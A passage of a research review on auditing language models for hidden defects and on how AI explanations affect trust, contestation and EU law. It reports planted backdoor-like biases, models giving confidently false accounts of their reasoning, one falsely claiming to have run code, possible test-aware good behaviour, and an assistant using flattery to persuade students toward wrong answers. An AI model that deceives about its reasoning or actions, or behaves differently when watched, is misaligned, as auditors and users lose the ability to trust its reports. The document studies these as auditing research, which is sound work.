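Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted a more realistic kind of defect. ("Model organism" is the field's term for a model with a planted defect.) They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to each have one of three biases when answering medical exam questions. Some versions diagnosed women with rheumatoid arthritis, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. The questions came in pairs that differed only in whether they mentioned the relevant patient trait, so the researchers could check that the trait triggered the biased answer.

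The audit covered 163 models that had learned their bias well enough. The auditing agent first saw ten of the model's biased answers, which gave it a large head start. It could then question the model and use steering, a sparse autoencoder or the Jacobian lens. Another language model scored its conclusion from 1 to 5. The agent was best at finding the race bias, then gender, then age. All three tools helped with race, where the agent was already strongest. Honesty steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21.

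The agent's success without white-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the model's written reasoning revealed the bias. Some of this may reflect differences between the three biases, but it makes sense that an agent that can read "because the patient is a woman" needs no other tool. The agent would probably do much worse if the model's reasoning didn't mention its bias, as it didn't in the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks.

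Ahsan and Wallace found this kind of silent bias, which nobody had planted, in two versions of Gemma 2. They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models and looked for the sparse autoencoder component that best predicted whether a patient was Black. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The component responded to phrases such as "African American" and to some conditions more common among Black patients. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

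They then amplified this component while the models read 500 other patient records and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying a component for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the written reasoning mentioned race.

This is good evidence that the models associate Black patients with violence. It is less clear how much race alone changed the answers, because a component that also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests may partly represent violence itself. Auditors could settle this by adding the patient's race to the text and comparing the answers with and without it.

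Finding the component was more useful than switching it off. The smaller model described the patient as Black in 88% of the stories it wrote about people with cocaine abuse. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the component reduced it to 46%. But switching it off did not reliably reduce bias on more realistic tasks, such as predicting risk from clinical notes.

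### When the model won't explain itself

If a model gives a true account of its own reasoning, an auditor can just ask. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, point out that this can make a white-box tool look better than it is, since the auditor might have got the same information by asking. They prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I)

Here I is the information the tool provides about the model's decision beyond what the auditor has from the examples, the model's explanation and the new case. If the explanation gives the full rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

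They controlled what the explanations revealed by training 720 small models to follow hidden rules, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car based on up to four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some didn't explain it, and some confidently described a false rule based on other facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus either the model's explanation or the output of one tool, and predicted its decisions in 90 new cases. The table shows the agent's average accuracy in per cent:

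| Available to the agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A true explanation helped more than any tool. When the explanation was false or missing, only gradients and relevance patching helped, by about 3 to 5 points. Both are forms of feature attribution. Circuit tracing, which maps the steps inside the model in more detail, didn't help.

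Zhong and colleagues also measured what the scores depended on. Scores from gradients and relevance patching depended mainly on whether the model's rule used a fact. Most of the others depended more on which fact it was. These scores showed, for instance, that the model had read the car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision. This resembles the problem in CHIVE, where the tools' output described the right parts of the prompt but not what caused what.

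Even the useful tools are less impressive when compared with a simple program that searched for rules consistent with the ten decisions. Without any access to the model, the program was right 77.1% of the time with no explanation and 78.5% with a false one, though it had the advantage of knowing what form the rules took. But relevance patching was much more helpful than the ten decisions alone for identifying which facts a rule used, scoring 78.4 out of 100 compared with 61.6. In an audit for discrimination, knowing that the model uses gender may matter more than predicting every decision.

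### Whether planted defects resemble natural ones

A success rate from an auditing game means little for real models if planted defects are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined this problem by planting the same harmless habits in many ways, such as mentioning submarines whenever the military came up or preferring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed a habit about equally often, then tried to detect it from the models' activations on unrelated text.

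Detection depended heavily on how the model had been trained. With an activation oracle, an auditing model identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in models that had learned it directly, but 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers had worked the habit into an existing stage of the model's general training, which is probably closer to how a natural habit would arise. The other tools showed similar differences, although the ranking of training methods varied by habit.

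Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason planted habits can be too easy to find. Training a model intensively on submarines can leave traces of submarines in its activations even when it processes text about something else, so an auditor can look for topics that don't belong. In the randomNum case, the cause was in the prompt, so nothing in the activations looked out of place. The comparison is imperfect because the goal in an auditing game is to find what is odd about a model in general, while the goal in CHIVE is to find what caused one particular response.

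Planting a defect can also damage a model. Wang and colleagues re-examined models from both of these projects and found that some had become worse at ordinary conversation. The reasoning of the Pando models they sampled had also become easy to tell apart from the original model's. When they retrained these models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 of the models with harmless habits, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

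These results conflict. Models that learned their habits in a more natural way were harder to read, while models that had stayed closer to the original were sometimes easier. In the medical models, the direction depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more about race in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about gender in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. There is therefore no simple way to adjust a success rate such as 58.0% to estimate how an agent would do on a commercial model. Comparing tools is safer if one tool beats another across many training methods, but the black-box tools in AuditBench did well only on some types of model. On the hardest type, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

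### How much access an auditor needs

The best argument for giving auditors more than chat access is that two models can be almost impossible to tell apart in conversation. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted in a model a preference for Fanta that appeared when someone asked about drinks and almost never otherwise. An auditing agent that didn't know the topic found the preference in 33% of sessions.

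The researchers then took the original model from which they had made the suspect model, attached a small add-on, and trained the add-on to match the suspect model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts. The add-on was too small to reproduce every difference between the two models, so it captured mainly the strongest one, and the resulting copy began to mention Fanta in unrelated conversations. The agent now found the preference in every session. For a planted preference for owls, its success rate rose from 37% to 70%.

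This worked with only one type of add-on. With two others, the agent's success rate for owls fell below 37%. Talaei and colleagues think it helped that the successful type was similar to the method they had used to plant the preferences, which a real auditor wouldn't know. But they saw similar amplification in a different family of models and after further training.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires permission to train the model. The researchers train a small share of the model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, because they expect a model that already has the behaviour to learn it faster. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it had no means of running, but it didn't do this on the researchers' test prompts. When they trained 5% of its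 parameters, its score for this behaviour reached 64% of the score after full training. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive earlier search had not found in this model, the figure was 0%.

The method also distinguished seven of the AuditBench models, including the one that invented citations, from a model without planted behaviours. The auditor has to suspect the behaviour but doesn't have to know which prompts trigger it. One concern is that some behaviours may simply be harder to teach, perhaps because earlier safety training discouraged them. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

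Both of these methods rely on output probabilities, a model to compare with, or permission to train, rather than on reading activations. Szablewski and colleagues also used a comparison model, getting their best results from activations by comparing them with those of a reference model. A company that pays someone to adapt a public model could realistically check the result this way, since it can get the original. However, the researchers note that many of the most advanced models have no natural reference.

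Access to activations is most clearly useful for testing a suspicion. Karvonen and Marks did this with the hiring models, and Ahsan and Wallace with models that read patient records. But when an auditor can test a suspicion by editing the prompt, doing so is usually simpler and the result is easier to interpret. A full CHIVE investigation costs about one or two dollars.

Auditors can't answer some questions by editing a prompt, such as whether a model might be behaving well because it suspects a test but never writes this down. Karvonen and colleagues note that developers already use white-box tools for such questions, where there is usually no other way to check the answer. That is a strong reason to give auditors access to activations, but it also leaves them little basis for trusting what they find there. An auditor who reports that a model privately suspected a test should also report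 how often the same tool gives that reading when the model has no reason to suspect one.

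## Effects of explanations on trust and public acceptance

An auditor who doubts a tool's output can edit the prompt and run the model again, but someone who loses a court case or is refused a loan has to decide whether to accept the explanation without being able to do this.

Studies of explanations often report effects on "trust", but the word covers four things that can change separately. A bank customer might say in a survey that the bank's lending model is trustworthy (stated trust), borrow as much as the model recommends (reliance), let a refusal stand without complaining (acceptance of a decision about oneself), or agree that banks should use such models (public support). A customer who distrusts the model may still accept its refusal because complaining takes time, so a survey score doesn't reliably predict the other three.

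### How much explanations raise stated trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. This is weak by most standards, though the abstract calls it moderate. Explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). Someone who rated a system above the median for explainability would have roughly a 56% chance of also being above the median for trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

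The results also varied a lot between studies. A common measure of this is

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q

where k is the number of studies and Q measures how widely their results scatter around the average. If the studies differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, so more than three-quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies, such as the kind of system or explanation. A designer therefore can't assume that a particular explanation will raise trust. A correlation also doesn't show that explanations cause trust, because people who like a system may rate it highly on everything.

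Single experiments can produce much larger effects. In a loan-approval task described in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports 3.41 without explanations and 3.99 with full ones. The gains from interactive and full explanations are about 1.8 and 0.8 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 for a correlation of 0.2 if half the participants get explanations. In the code-review experiment, each software engineer tried every version, so participants could easily guess what the researchers were comparing. Other experiments have found no significant effect on trust, including one that increased transparency in a simulated military task, cited in the review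 *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*.

A separate meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), found that explanations add little to people's performance beyond what AI advice alone achieves, so improved performance gives people little reason for more trust.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If an explanation raises trust by informing people, an empty one shouldn't work. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested a version of this idea in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* by having someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of those asked agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies". With 20 pages, only 24% agreed whether they heard the empty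 reason or none, while 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. The empty explanations produced similar levels of trust to the real ones. With only 30 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it shows that an empty explanation may be enough but not that content is irrelevant. The photocopier results suggest that people look harder at a reason when more is at stake, so empty explanations may be less effective for a prison sentence than for a food recommendation.

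An explanation can also affect trust in the organisation that provides it. *AI algorithm transparency pipelines for trust not prisms* (2025) found that transparency works partly as a signal that an organisation is accountable. But an unaccountable organisation can send the same signal, because generating a paragraph of explanation takes almost no effort.

### From stated trust to reliance

Trust matters for catching errors mainly because it affects whether people check. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its recommendations. They also used its explanations somewhat more often (r = 0.26). Those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An explanation that dispels such doubts might therefore remove the reason to look at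 the evidence, but the study can't establish this because its findings are correlations.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience corrects misplaced trust. In the first three of its four experiments, psychology students each answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had told the assistant, GPT-4.5, which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

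In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, and the assistant was right for about half the students. In the third, it was a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the assistant was always wrong. The table shows how many students adopted its answer to the fifth question:

| Student's position on the fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant right every time before | Right half the time | Never right |
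|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, students were not significantly more likely to be persuaded by an assistant that had just been right four times than by one that had just been wrong four times. In the second experiment, they reported more trust in the reliable assistant, estimating that it made fewer mistakes (3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the one that was never right), but they followed both equally often.

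Feedback helped students resist a bad assistant, but it also made them more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong. Of the students in the third experiment who had seen the assistant proved right four times, two-thirds then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback had taught them how reliable the assistant was on average, but not how to recognise an individual mistake.

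Jones and colleagues also tested hints that only stated an answer. In the third experiment, these hints changed 17% of students' answers to the fifth question, while conversations changed 42%. The assistant's arguments probably account for some of the difference, but a conversation also allows flattery, which was the tactic most associated with success. In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65%).

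GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade, and a commercial assistant would rarely be wrong four times in a row. But real users may get even less feedback than the students did. Someone who takes an assistant's advice on diet or a career may not find out for years whether it was good, and even then could blame something else. A rejected loan applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid.

### Accepting an unfavourable court ruling

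Courts already use AI in several countries. Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems* mentions sentencing in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia, and the selection of appeals in Colombia's constitutional court. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case that a court had decided with AI assistance. Participants either received no explanation, learned how the AI worked (a process explanation), or learned how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation). ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives these average ratings out of 7:

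| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

The researchers attribute the rise in trust to people feeling fairly treated and, above all, respected. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Those percentages may be too high, since participants rated both respect and trust, and a generally good impression would raise both ratings. Participants also had nothing to lose and no lawyer to advise them, so their stated intentions only roughly indicate how many people would appeal.

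The results don't show whether the explanations discouraged only unfounded appeals or justified ones too. Suppose a court issues 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds. Without explanations, 60% of the people who lose appeal, so 40 wrong rulings stand. If explanations cut the appeal rate to 45% for everyone, 55 wrong rulings stand. If they cut it to 45% only for people whose rulings were correct, 40 wrong rulings still stand and the court avoids 135 unfounded appeals. The average intention to appeal would fall in both cases. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to give some participants a ruling that contained an error and test whether the explanation helped them find it.

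Other experiments confirm that reasons make decisions seem fairer. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found this with 4,250 participants in three scenarios involving public decisions. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) found that people considered an AI judge less fair than a human one, but that the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. Perceived fairness matters to courts because people are more willing to obey a system they consider just. But like the ratings of lending models in earlier experiments, it doesn't measure whether the decisions are fair.

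Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations in the UK, found no study of how people were affected when AI helped to triage, advise on or decide their cases.

### Whether the public would give up accuracy for explanation

People may want explanations for decisions in general even if they have never received one themselves. In *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues asked two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days, to choose between AI systems that offered different combinations of accuracy and explanation. The systems were for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and deciding which offenders to send to a rehabilitation programme.

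In the two medical settings, the jurors favoured accuracy over explanation. In hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanation at least as much as accuracy. They argued that an accurate medical decision matters greatly to the patient, whereas a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. They also expected explanations to help people find and correct bias.

Part of this demand rests on the expectation that explanations will help people discover discrimination. A rejected applicant may well learn from an explanation, but most of the experiments on bias give little reason to think that it would help them do this. The jurors also knew how accurate each system was, whereas an employer may have no good estimate of how often its screening software is wrong. People may want an explanation partly because they don't believe the stated accuracy.

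*Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven survey studies with 2,475 participants. Participants wanted AI decisions to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first under those same conditions. This fits the jurors' views on kidney transplants better than their views on criminal justice, where the stakes are also high. The jurors had five days to hear evidence and discuss it, so their answers may be more considered, but 36 people are too few to represent a country.

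### What European law requires

EU law gives people a right to an explanation in three places:

| | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, human intervention and a review |
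| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

The leading case on the GDPR began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes how CK's request for an explanation from the assessment firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22. On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that the firm had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every calculation would not be enough. A company that claims a trade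 secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation could help an applicant who wants to reapply, but it doesn't show whether the refusal was justified.

The earlier SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 established that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The Consumer Credit Directive goes further, because automated processing only has to be involved in the assessment. Its provisions have applied since 20 November 2026.

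It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended its timetable, partly because technical standards were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the main rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for recruitment and credit scoring, now apply only from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change Article 86 or add it to the list of postponed provisions, so the right appears to be in force already. However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027, and a court may have to settle the point.

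Article 86 is also limited to cases where EU law doesn't already provide the same right (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), so many loan applicants will have to rely on the other two laws. The Act's introductory text describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the AI's output (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86*). That covers more than solely automated decisions, but an employer might still say that its recruiter gave the AI's score little weight.

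These rights exist so that people can contest decisions. According to the Court's press release on CK's case, the person must be able to "understand and challenge" the decision. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. People are often better than any auditor at spotting errors in their own data. Suppose the invented lender from earlier tells a woman that it refused her because of a break in her employment. If she never had one, she will spot the mistake at once, and she may be the only person who can.

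She still couldn't see that the lender approves men more often than women. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people need explanations to detect discrimination as well as errors. But finding a gap in approval rates requires checking the system as a whole, and under the AI Act such checks are among the high-risk requirements that the amendment postponed. If Article 86 already applies, applicants can ask for explanations more than a year before those checks become mandatory.

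### Whether explanations are owed even if they detect nothing

Some people think a court or a bank owes an explanation to anyone it turns down, whatever the effect on error rates, because giving reasons treats people as able to understand a decision and respond to it. The dissertation *Enabling contestation* draws on four theories of procedural justice to argue that people should be able to contest a judge's use of AI. One can value that ability because it corrects mistakes, but also because it respects the person, and the second reason would hold even if no appeal succeeded. The Dublin experiment suggests that people experience explanations as a form of respect.

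The opposing view is that an explanation does harm if it raises trust without revealing faults. People who feel reassured may check and appeal less, so more mistakes go uncorrected. The organisation using the AI system has an incentive to prefer reassuring explanations because every appeal costs it money, and it can cite satisfaction surveys as proof that they work. In some experiments, written explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, which supports this concern, though the effect was often small or uncertain.

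Defenders of explanations can reply that extra trust is sometimes warranted. If a model makes better decisions than the people it replaces, distrusting it also does harm, and someone with a hopeless case is better off not paying for an appeal. The disagreement then depends partly on whether explanations increase acceptance of right decisions more than of wrong ones. The trust meta-analysis can't show whether they do, because it correlates explainability with trust without separating warranted trust from misplaced trust.

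The argument from respect can justify an honest explanation that helps nobody find a fault, but it can't justify an empty one, even if people like it. A court that gives a pleasant but false account of its reasoning misleads the person, even if they go home satisfied. SmarterArticles describes a Polish legal scholar's claim that technical explanations amount to a "regulatory fiction". If the claim is right, it is as much of a problem for someone who cares about respect as for someone who cares about errors.

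A court that introduces explanations could use its own records to get some evidence on whether they discourage all appeals equally or only weak ones. In an invented example, 600 people appealed without explanations and 60 of them won, a success rate of 10%. If explanations discourage everyone equally, the number of appeals falls to 450 and the rate stays at 10%. If they discourage only people with weak cases, the number falls to 465 and the rate rises to about 13%. The court would also need independent reviewers to check a sample of the rulings that nobody appealed, because any mistakes in those rulings would have gone uncorrected.
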